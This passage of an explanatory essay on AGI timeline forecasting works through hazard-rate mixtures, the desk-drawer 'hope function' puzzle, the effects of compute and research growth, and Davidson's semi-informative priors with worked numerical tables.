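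In November, Zhao showed that the data don't support that conclusion. METR's curves combine many tasks, some harder per minute than others. The easier ones are more likely to be completed at any length, so a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can have a falling hazard rate overall. Zhao simulated such a mixture, with k = 1 within every task, and a Weibull fit to the combined results gave k = 0.53. A measured value below 1 is compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay level or rise within each task. Ord had warned of this in a footnote to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*.

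Running an agent several times on the same task helps show whether tasks of a given length differ in difficulty. If they were all equally hard, the chance that two runs both succeed would be the square of the chance that one does. If some are harder than others, two runs on the same task will both succeed or both fail more often than equal difficulty would predict. The tasks in METR's data do differ in this way. Zhao cites an analysis in which the repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

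Other researchers compared the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time with the length at which four runs out of four succeed half the time. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, the first length should be four times the second. They found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model, this ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which would mean that failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, the reverse of the February conclusion.

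Even that isn't settled, because it relies on the first steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on chains of simple arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Repeated runs can show that tasks differ, but only a controlled experiment can show what happens within a task. Researchers can't do even repeated runs for AGI, because they can't rerun the history of AI research.

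### What if effort doubled?

Even if the learning and slowdown explanations give the same probability for every date, the choice between them matters for predicting what would happen if the world put twice as much effort into AGI.

Assume that doubling the effort doubles the true hazard rate at every moment. Under the learning explanation, each component's rate doubles, so every e^(-λt) in the mixture becomes e^(-2λt). The survival curve becomes S(2t), and ten years of doubled effort are worth twenty ordinary years. Under the slowdown explanation, there is one known rate that declines with the calendar, and doubling it squares the survival curve, giving S(t)². In the worked example the results are:

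| Period | Chance of AGI, normal effort | Doubled effort, learning | Doubled effort, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 29% | 42% | 50% |
| 50 years | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 80% | 96% |

These are the formulas for two runs of an AI agent, applied to two research teams of equal size. If everyone knows how hard AGI is, the teams' failures are independent and the chance that both fail is S(t)². If nobody knows, the failures are linked, because an AGI that is too hard for one team is probably too hard for the other. The difference is clearest in the last row. Under the learning explanation, 20% is the probability that AGI never comes, and no amount of extra effort changes that. Under the slowdown explanation, 20% is the chance of failing before the money runs out, and a second equal effort reduces it to 4%.

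Under both explanations, the yearly chance jumps from 4.4% to 8.8% when effort doubles. After that, it falls faster under the learning explanation, because failure at double effort is stronger evidence that AGI is hard.

The two explanations also imply different ways to reverse the fall. Under both, the yearly chance is 1.5% in year 20. If it fell because funding dwindled, restoring the funding brings the yearly chance back to 4.4%. If the forecaster has instead been learning from the years without AGI, effort never dropped, so getting back to 4.4% would take about three times the original effort, and the yearly chance would then start falling again.

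A real slowdown could also come from AI research running out of easy ideas. Vaupel and Yashin note a similar pattern in oil exploration, where finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling over the previous century, probably because companies found the biggest and easiest fields first, even if geologists were becoming more skilled. If AI research followed this pattern, the yearly chance of AGI would depend on how much effort had already gone in, not on the date. Doubling the effort would use up the easy ideas twice as fast, so the survival curve would be S(2t), exactly as under the learning explanation. Comparing different levels of effort can therefore distinguish learning from a loss of funding, but not from a shortage of easy ideas.

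## When does the yearly chance rise instead?

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. Each drawer they open and find empty makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk at all, but more likely that it is in the next drawer.

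*Diminishing Hopes*, a page on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, adds two imaginary locked drawers to the desk's eight to stand for "somewhere else". Each of the ten drawers then has a 10% chance of holding the letter. After k drawers turn out to be empty, 10 − k remain, of which 8 − k are unlocked. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore (8 − k)/(10 − k), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − k).

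Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded searcher who forgets which drawers she has opened and may reopen one. If the letter is in the desk, she has a 1/8 chance of finding it on each search, no matter how many have failed.

| Failed searches | In the desk | In the next drawer | In the desk (forgetful searcher) | Found on the next search (forgetful searcher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
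| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

The forgetful search is a mixture of a constant hazard rate and "never", so both of its chances fall, as in the worked example. The methodical search has the same numbers as the earlier example in which AGI could arrive in any of the next eight years, because each failure permanently rules out one place where the letter could be. A forecaster who thinks AI research works like this can become more doubtful that AGI will ever come, yet give it a higher chance of arriving in the coming year than they gave it for the year before.

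Most people find the puzzle hard. Falk and colleagues gave two problems each to 61 American high-school seniors and psychology undergraduates, using the desk and an equivalent story about waiting for a late-night bus. Only 12 students gave answers in which the overall chance fell and the next chance rose, and nobody got the numbers right. In two-thirds of the answers, the student kept one figure fixed, either the 80% chance that the letter was in the desk or the 10% chance for each unopened drawer.

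Falk and colleagues suspect that the students saw probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what they knew. Some had learned in statistics classes that past coin flips don't affect later ones, and applied the lesson where it doesn't hold. Showing new students a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, helped a lot. A third of 54 students got the numbers right, and in a later survey of 109 students, 56% of the answers were correct. But none of these 163 students went on to solve the bus problem, which needs the same reasoning.

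### Rising rates against growing doubt

If the component rates change, the mixture's hazard rate h changes by their average slope minus their variance, which comes from the shifting weights:

dh/dt = Σw(dλ/dt) − Var(λ)

Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, prove this for any mixture. In their example, half of a group of childless women are married. The rate of first births is 0.5 a year for the married women and 0.1 for the unmarried women, and both rates are rising by 0.02 a year. Each rate is 0.2 away from the average of 0.3, so the variance is 0.04. The rate for the whole group changes by the average rise minus the variance, which is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02 a year.

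The condition for a rise is simpler if only one component can produce AGI and the other is "never". Let λ be the first component's hazard rate and v the weight on "never". The yearly chance of AGI rises when

(dλ/dt) / λ > vλ

The left-hand side is the percentage growth of λ. If λ is 0.10 and "never" has 20% of the weight, λ has to grow by more than 2% a year to outweigh the forecaster's growing doubt. If "never" has 50%, λ has to grow by more than 5% a year.

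The methodical search always meets this condition. In a continuous version of it, λ is 1 divided by the search time that remains, and it grows at a percentage rate of λ, which is more than vλ. Because the desk has a last drawer, the chance for the next drawer keeps rising no matter how doubtful the searcher becomes.

Without an end point like this, the mixture's rate can fall even when component rates rise very quickly. *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates* (Gurland and Sethuraman, 1994) describes a population in which 95% of items have a failure rate of 20e^t and the other 5% have a constant rate of 1. At the start, the average slope of the rates is 19 and their variance is 17.1, so the pooled rate rises slightly. By t = 0.0054, the variance has reached the average slope and the pooled rate starts to fall, with about nine-tenths of the exponential-rate items still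 working. Gurland and Sethuraman show that adding some constant-rate items can eventually reverse the rise for all the usual textbook distributions with rising failure rates, but they also construct an unusual distribution for which it can't.

So a forecaster's overall yearly chance of AGI can fall even if they believe the yearly chance is rising under nearly every hypothesis they take seriously. A small weight on a much slower hypothesis can be enough to cause this.

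### AGI in several steps

A component's rate could rise if AGI needs several breakthroughs. Davidson finds it intuitive that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957, when researchers had barely started.

Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, each with a constant hazard rate μ. Then

S(t) = (1 + μt)e^(-μt)

h(t) = μ²t / (1 + μt)

The hazard rate starts at zero and climbs towards μ as the forecaster becomes more confident that only one step is left. With μ = 0.20, it is 13% after ten years without AGI. By then there is a two-thirds chance that researchers have made the first breakthrough, which would make the rate 20%, and a one-third chance that they haven't, which would make it zero.

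Uncertainty about difficulty works against this rise. We can see how much by giving the fast and slow components of the worked example two steps each, with rates of 0.20 and 0.02 per step. Their mean waits stay at 10 and 100 years.

| Years without AGI | Yearly chance, one step | Yearly chance, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
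| 20 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

With two steps, the yearly chance rises for about six years. It then falls because the fast component loses weight faster than its rate rises. After 20 years, the yearly chance is slightly lower than it would be with one step.

Davidson builds two models of this kind. In his "conjunctive" model, AGI needs several independent achievements that people can work on in parallel, such as automating teaching and automating driving. Each achievement has its own uncertain difficulty, and the chance of AGI by a given year is the product of the chances that each has been achieved by then. In his "sequential" model, people must complete the steps in order. He sets the first-trial probabilities so that AGI has about a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years, however many achievements it needs.

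In the conjunctive model, the yearly chance starts very low, rises a lot and then slowly falls. It overtakes the yearly chance in the one-step model after 25 to 50 years, even if AGI needs 1,000 achievements. With ten sequential steps, overtaking it takes about 50 years.

By 2020, the extra steps no longer made AGI look less likely. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the one-step model gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance was 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with 100. A longer list of requirements raised the chance because Davidson kept the 100-year chance fixed, so any probability he took from the early decades had to go to later ones. If the extra requirements also make AGI harder, the 100-year chance should be lower too.

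The result also depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Someone who knew that researchers still had several to go would give a lower figure. Davidson's other main assumption, which he calls "fairly unrealistic", is that you can't learn anything about the difficulty of one achievement from the difficulty of the others. The two-step version of the worked example doesn't make this assumption, because its steps are either both easy or both hard. A long wait is then evidence that both are hard, which helps to explain why the rise ends so soon.

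Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, studies how households save when they expect AI to replace human labour and greatly speed up economic growth. The model involves several breakthroughs, and both their number and the monthly chance of making one are uncertain. Maresca fits the model to forecasts from Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The model stops after 60 years and assigns all the remaining probability to "never", so "never" includes any arrival after year 60.

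Households in this model learn each year only whether the technology has arrived. Maresca calls this "passive learning" and suggests extending the model so that they also count breakthroughs. In the example with μ = 0.20, a forecaster at year ten who knew whether the first breakthrough had happened would replace the 13% with 20% if it had and zero if it had not.

### An even spread over computing power

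The yearly chance can also rise if a forecaster spreads probability evenly over a limited range of difficulty, as in the desk puzzle. Davidson considers a model that does this for the computing power needed to develop AGI.

The lower limit is 10^21 arithmetic operations, Davidson's estimate of what it takes to run a human brain for two weeks. He reasons that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to fix its faults. The upper limit is 10^41 operations, Cotra's estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The two limits are 20 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, apart. Davidson sets aside 20% for the possibility that the upper limit isn't enough and divides the other 80% equally, which gives each order of magnitude 4%.

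After k orders of magnitude without AGI, the chance that the next one is enough is

0.04 / (1 − 0.04k)

| Orders of magnitude tried | Chance for the next order | Weight on "more than evolution used" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 33% |
| 15 | 10% | 50% |
| 19 | 17% | 83% |

This is the desk puzzle again, with 25 drawers of which five are locked.

Davidson estimated that AI developers had covered 2.7 of the 20 orders by 2020. If the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million, they would cover about 3.3 more, so the chance of AGI by then would be (3.3 × 0.04) / (1 − 2.7 × 0.04), or 15%. If it cost $100 billion, the chance would be 29%. Companies have since spent more than $100 million on single training runs, so the 15% estimate is out of date.

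He compares this with a model that has the same lower limit and a 50% chance of AGI by the upper limit. In that model, each 1% increase in computing power has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so every failure lowers the estimated chance that the next increase will succeed. The corresponding chances are 13% and 22%.

The two models differ mainly in whether the range has an end. Davidson prefers the even spread for people who are confident that AGI would arrive by the time developers could use as much computation as evolution did. The case for that confidence is that evolution produced human intelligence. But developers would have to know which features of animals and their environments to simulate. A simulation that left out an important feature might produce nothing interesting, however long it ran, and shortcuts to save computing power could remove such features. Someone persuaded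 by this objection could raise the reserve from 20% to 50%. The chance for the next order would then rise more gently, from 2.5% at the start to 3.3% after ten orders.

### Inputs that grow quickly

The yearly chance also depends on how quickly computing power grows. At 10^27 operations, six of the 20 orders of magnitude have been covered, and the next has a 5.3% chance of being enough. If the computing power used for the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, covering an order of magnitude takes about 20 months, and the yearly chance is 3.2%. If it grew by only 35% a year, roughly the long-run rate of improvement in the best chips, covering an order of magnitude would take nearly eight years, and the yearly chance would be 0.7%.

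The researcher Carl Shulman has used this reasoning to argue that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now. Developers are scaling up computing power several times faster than they did for most of the history of AI, so they are also moving several times faster through the amounts that AGI might require.

Growing inputs raise the yearly chance of AGI if they are the inputs that AGI needs. But AGI may depend on new ideas about intelligence, and the supply of people who can produce these has grown much more slowly than computing power. Many new researchers work on variations of the same methods, and exploring those faster doesn't help if AGI requires a different approach. If each insight depends on the one before, hiring more people also saves little time.

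This reply was stronger when only people could supply the ideas. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI proved in September 2026 that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. These results show that more computing power can also increase the supply of ideas, although these ideas are about mathematics rather than how to build AGI.

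Growing effort has a similar effect in the worked example. Suppose each component's hazard rate is proportional to the effort going into AI. At the start, the variance is 0.0021 and the yearly chance is 0.044, so effort has to grow by 0.0021 / 0.044, or 4.8% a year, to keep the yearly chance from falling. The next table compares constant effort, effort that grows continuously at 10% a year, and effort that grows at that rate for ten years and then stays constant.

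| Years without AGI | Constant effort | Growing effort | Growth stops in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

If research effort keeps growing, the yearly chance of AGI rises at first, then declines as the fast hypothesis loses weight. It rises again after about year 17, because effort is by then so great that AGI could come soon even if it is hard. By year 40, researchers have done so much work without success that "never" is almost the only hypothesis left, and the yearly chance drops sharply.

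### "This decade or bust"

If fast growth raises the yearly chance, the end of that growth should lower it. Dwarkesh Patel drew this conclusion in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he argued that this can't continue past 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that can go into training. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers will already have found the easiest improvements. He therefore wrote that the yearly chance of AGI "craters". He summed this up as "this decade or bust", but added that he meant only a lower yearly chance after that. He still gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work.

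The claim that growth in computing power must slow is hard to dispute. If computing power grows fourfold a year while chips improve by 35%, spending has to triple each year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed by one costing $243 billion in five years and $59 trillion in ten, about half of the world's yearly output. The date is less certain, since faster progress in chips or a greater willingness to spend could delay the slowdown by a few years.

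How far the yearly chance would then fall depends on how effort translates into progress. The table above assumes that progress depends on the total amount of work. When growth stops, researchers keep working at the high level they have reached, so the yearly chance falls gradually, from 4.7% to 2.5% over five years. If progress instead depends on how many orders of magnitude effort grows by, the chance falls immediately. Slowing the growth of computing power from fourfold to 35% a year would cut the yearly chance from 3.2% to 0.7%, even though developers would be using more computing power than ever. The steep fall Patel expects requires something close to this second assumption.

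A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied in a comment on the essay that AI could prevent the fall in the yearly chance by taking over AI research. The co-author argues that algorithms will improve faster once AI can program better than the best humans, and faster still once AI does all of the research. Innovations that now seem likely to arrive in 2032 could then come years earlier.

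Li and colleagues study a model of this feedback loop, in which better software does more research and so produces still better software. The result depends on r, the ratio of how strongly progress responds to extra research effort to how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The model produces runaway growth, with each round of improvement coming sooner than the last, only if r is above 1. They set r to 1.386, from an earlier paper's central estimates, but only as an illustration.

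Patel's argument about algorithms would not hold if r were above 1, because AI would find new improvements faster than the easy ones ran out. But the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If progress depends on running ever larger experiments, a shortage of chips would slow the AI researchers too. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it rules out infinite growth in finite time, although growth still accelerates if r is above 1.

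The evidence so far doesn't settle the value of r. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that this measures how long the agents run, not how much useful research they do, and that people still have to steer them.

Acceleration would also be hard to detect early. Li and colleagues derive a formula for how many improvements it takes to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. It assumes an idealised observer who sees every improvement and knows what acceleration to look for. If each improvement makes software 10% better, r is 1.386 and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, the observer needs to see about 29 improvements. By then the software would be about 16 times better than at the start.

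Even someone certain that r is above 1 could see the yearly chance of runaway growth fall after a long enough wait. They might not know how far above 1 it is, and values very close to 1 allow extremely long waits. Li and colleagues show that if such values are plausible enough, the probability that growth hasn't run away by time t eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The hazard rate is then also about 1/t, as it was for a forecaster who began with a uniform prior over constant rates.

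## What do seventy years of AI research without AGI show?

Davidson's 2021 report is the main attempt to answer this question. He gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. To isolate what the long wait implies, he deliberately ignored how capable AI systems were and how quickly they were improving, so he never meant this as a complete forecast. Some of his assumptions are now out of date, but most of his reasoning doesn't depend on them.

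### One formula, four inputs

Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. After n failed trials, the forecaster's chance of success on the next one is

1 / (N + n/v)

The first-trial probability is 1/N, so a larger N means AGI seemed harder before anyone tried to build it. The number v, which he calls "virtual successes", determines how quickly failures lower the forecaster's estimate. The name comes from imagining that the forecaster saw v successes in vN trials before research began. The other two inputs are the start date, which determines how many failures to count, and the clock, which defines one trial.

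Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. The formula is the discrete version of the hazard rate under a gamma prior, a / (b + t), with a = v and b = vN.

In the formula 1/(N + n/v), N reflects the forecaster's initial doubt and n/v reflects the doubt added by n failures, where v is the number of virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and one trial per year from 1956, the 64 failures by 2020 lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Most of the final denominator therefore comes from the initial doubt.

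Davidson gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar country who has seen ten dry days in a row. If the visitor first thought that rain was 50% likely on any day, their estimate for tomorrow is now 1/12. If they first thought it was 2% likely, the same dry spell lowers their estimate much less, from 1/50 to 1/60.

The choice of v is a judgement about how far a given run of failures should move someone. For a first-trial probability of 1/100:

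| Virtual successes | Chance after 50 failures | Chance after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

He finds the top row too extreme, because fifty failures aren't surprising when each trial had a 1% chance. The bottom row barely changes after a hundred failures, which would make sense only for someone who already knew almost exactly how hard AGI is. He therefore prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

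With v = 1 the arithmetic becomes very simple. The first trial fails with probability (N − 1)/N, the second with probability N/(N + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together nearly everything cancels, and the probability of n failures in a row is

(N − 1) / (N − 1 + n)

AGI therefore has a 50% chance of arriving within the first N − 1 trials. For N = 300, the probability of no AGI is 299/363 by 2020 and 299/379 by 2036. Dividing the second by the first gives 363/379, the probability of no AGI by 2036 given none by 2020, so someone in 2020 should give AGI a 4.2% chance of arriving by 2036.

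### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Of the four inputs, the first-trial probability affects the answer most, and it is also the hardest to pin down. Davidson compares AGI with four groups of other achievements:

| Comparison | Evidence | First-trial probability for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to develop | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
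| Other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | Perhaps ten, of which fewer than 0.5 should arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two: the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being settled each year | About 1/170 |

He gives the most weight to the ambitious technologies. That list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, and he reads it cautiously partly to correct for this. He gives the least weight to the mathematical conjectures, which have the best data but resemble AGI the least. From all four he arrives at a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and says that someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

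The limit based on other technologies is a check on the whole method. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or a cure for ageing. If every ambitious goal gets a high first-trial probability, the method predicts more technological revolutions per decade than have ever occurred. Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this for future work.

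Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, mistakenly gives the 4% as his first-trial probability. A first-trial probability of 4% would have given a 15% chance by 2036.

### How the weights moved

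Davidson also spreads weight over several first-trial probabilities and updates the weights on the years without AGI, as in the worked example. In one case, he gives first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 equal weight in 1956. The probability of no AGI by 2020 is 12% under 1/10, 61% under 1/100 and 94% under 1/1000. Multiplying each starting weight by the matching probability and rescaling gives weights in 2020 of 7.4%, 36% and 56%.

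This lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 5.4%. A forecaster who kept the weights equal would have said 9.5%.

The same formula gives the weights for other years, including 2026, when the count reaches 70 failures:

| Year | Failures | Weight on 1/10 | Weight on 1/100 | Weight on 1/1000 | Chance for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.7% |
| 1966 | 10 | 20% | 38% | 42% | 1.4% |
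| 1976 | 20 | 15% | 39% | 46% | 0.9% |
| 2020 | 64 | 7.4% | 36% | 56% | 0.37% |
| 2026 | 70 | 7.0% | 36% | 57% | 0.35% |

The six years since 2020 have barely changed the forecaster's outlook. In 2020 they gave AGI a 5.4% chance of arriving within sixteen years, and in 2026 they give it a 5.1% chance of arriving within the next sixteen. Their probability of AGI by 2036 has fallen further, from 5.4% to 3.3%, mainly because only ten years are left.

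More than half of the total shift had happened by 1966, because the first few failures contradicted the optimistic prior most sharply. Under the 1/10 hypothesis, the yearly chance of AGI is uncertain and averages 10% at the start. By 2020, after 64 failures, that average had fallen to 1/74. Six more years without AGI are only weak evidence against a chance that low.

This is why the optimistic hypothesis still has 7% of the weight in 2026, whereas the fast component of the worked example has 0.1% after seventy years. The fast component has a fixed rate of 0.10, so each year without AGI counts against it as heavily as the last. People who say the long wait has refuted the idea that AGI is easy have something like this fixed rate in mind. The wait has refuted a constant 10% chance of AGI each year, but it is weaker evidence against the view that AGI might have been easy and that nobody could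 be sure.

Updating the weights matters even less if the forecaster stays within Davidson's preferred range. With equal initial weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.2% if the weights stay fixed and 4.4% if they are updated.

### Setting the weights as if it were 1956

These calculations assume that the initial weights don't already reflect the years without AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 finds the optimism of the 1950s absurd in hindsight and starts with weights of 7.4%, 36% and 56% on the three first-trial probabilities. Those weights are right for 2020, but applying Bayes' rule to the 64 years without AGI would count those years twice. The weights would become 1.2%, 29% and 70%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 5.4% to 3.9%.

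Davidson warns against this. The forecaster has to ask instead what would have been reasonable in 1956, given how other ambitious projects had gone.

This is difficult for anyone who knows how things turned out. His comparison groups help because they draw on the history of physics, industry and mathematics instead of the history of AI, but they don't remove the problem entirely. He avoids first-trial probabilities above 1/20 partly because, after the wait until 2020, they would leave a forecaster far too confident that AGI is impossible. That uses the years without AGI to choose the prior, which is close to what he warns against. It is defensible if the forecaster has separate grounds for believing AGI is possible, and he points to human brains, which show that general intelligence can exist.

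### When did the attempt begin?

The year 1956 is a natural place to start counting. The count could also start around 1945, with the first digital computers, or around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. One could also argue for starting around 2000, on the grounds that the attempt could not have succeeded earlier. By then $1 billion could buy a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second, a rough estimate of what the human brain does.

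Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 for each start date, with calendar years as trials and one virtual success:

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

The last column is misleading because it counts a Bronze Age year the same as a twentieth-century year. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 came to between 139 and 220 trials instead of nearly 7,000. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 3%.

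A later start date changes the forecast most for optimists. With an initial estimate of 1/50, it raises the chance of AGI from 12% to 19%, because it leaves out 44 failures that would have lowered that chance substantially. It makes no visible difference at 1/1000, because a forecaster who starts with that estimate hardly learns anything from the failures.

The effect on a mixture is larger still. If the trials for the three equally weighted first-trial probabilities start in 2000 instead of 1956, the 1/10 hypothesis keeps 15% of the weight in 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 11% instead of 5.4%. Each year without AGI after 2020 also lowers the estimate more, because fewer failures came before it. Between 2020 and 2026, the chance of AGI within the next sixteen years falls from 11% to 9%, compared with a fall from 5.4% to 5.1% with the 1956 start.

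There is a good case for starting the count late if computers before 2000 were too weak. But someone who dislikes what the failures imply can always say that serious work began only recently, and can move the date forward again in ten years. Like the weights, the start date should be chosen for a reason that would seem just as good if nobody knew how the early attempts had ended.

### Counting by researchers or by computing power

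The number of people doing AI research grew from a handful in 1960 to tens of thousands in 2020. Counting each calendar year as one trial ignores that growth, so Davidson also used researcher-years and computing power.

Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far as one trial. He rejects the obvious alternative, counting each researcher-year as a trial, because it gives unreasonable results. If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, the yearly chance of AGI settles at around 11% and stays there, even after a thousand years of failure, because the number of new trials each year grows as fast as the number of past failures.

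He justifies this with a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier progress makes further progress easier and negative if it makes further progress harder. If φ is below 1, the solution is A = kR^m, where R is the total number of researcher-years, m = 1/(1 − φ) and k is another constant. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by the same percentage, however large R already is. With φ = 0.5, for example, A rises by 2.01%. Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

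On this clock, the number of trials per year depends on how quickly the field grows. He takes 4.3% a year as typical, the rate at which the number of US researchers grew between 1930 and 2014, and sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at this rate gets the same forecast as it would with calendar years. AI research grew at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so its trials came roughly 2.6 times as fast. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 164 trials, and the next 16 years as about 41. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 41 / (299 + 164 + 41), or about 8%, compared with 4% for calendar years.

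Counting more trials per year adds past failures as well as future opportunities. If every year counts as k trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16k / (299 + 80k). This rises with k but stays below 16/80, or 20%, because the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 are a fifth of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson starts with the amount of computation one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computation for the language model GPT-3. Together, the lower price and higher spending amount to an increase of nearly 18 orders of magnitude in 64 years. Davidson forecasts a further increase of 3.3 to 6.3 orders of magnitude by 2036, depending on how much developers spend.

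His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 on all three clocks were:

| Clock | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The 15% reflects partly the clock and partly where the counting starts. It averages several models, half of which start counting only at 10^21 operations, his brain-based lower limit. Without these late starts, the central estimate for computing power would be about 12%.

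A forecaster unsure which clock is right can give each a weight, and the years without AGI then shift these weights too. Suppose calendar years start with half the weight, and the other half goes to a version of the computing-power clock under which AGI was likely to come early. By 2020, the years without AGI have cut that version's weight to 23% and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 13% to 8.3%. A fast clock loses less weight if counting begins later. If the number of researchers grows by 21% a year, the researcher-year clock falls from 50% to 38% of the weight when counting begins in 1956, but only to 48% when it begins in 2000.

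For his overall central estimate, Davidson gives each clock an initial weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. This gives the 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. More pessimistic inputs lower the 2036 figure to 1%, and more optimistic ones raise it to 18%.

### Is the wait strong evidence against AGI by 2036?

Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below 15%, but doesn't justify a probability below 5%. Decades of failed attempts are therefore weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than people commonly argue.

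This is because, with one virtual success, the failures only add 64 to the formula's denominator. If they were the only reason for doubt, the yearly chance of AGI would be about 1/64 and the chance by 2036 about 20%. Someone who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2036 would need an N of about 1,500. Nearly all of that person's doubt must predate 1956 or come from evidence outside the model, such as the weaknesses of current systems.

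This depends on v. If the forecaster started out very optimistic, the chance of AGI by 2036 is roughly 1 − (64/80)^v, which is 20% for v = 1, 11% for v = 0.5 and 2% for v = 0.1. With a low enough v, the wait alone can bring the chance well below 5%.

Davidson excludes such low values because they suit someone who knew in advance that AGI would be either very easy or very hard. But a split into fast, slow and never expresses roughly this belief. In the worked example, the yearly chance of AGI falls from 4.4% to 0.5% over seventy years, about as far as it would fall with v = 0.4. The forecaster in that example still gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving in the sixteen years after year 70, because the slow component's rate is as high as 1% a year. Davidson's conclusion therefore holds under a fairly sharp split, but not for someone who thought that AGI would either come within a few decades or take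 thousands of years.

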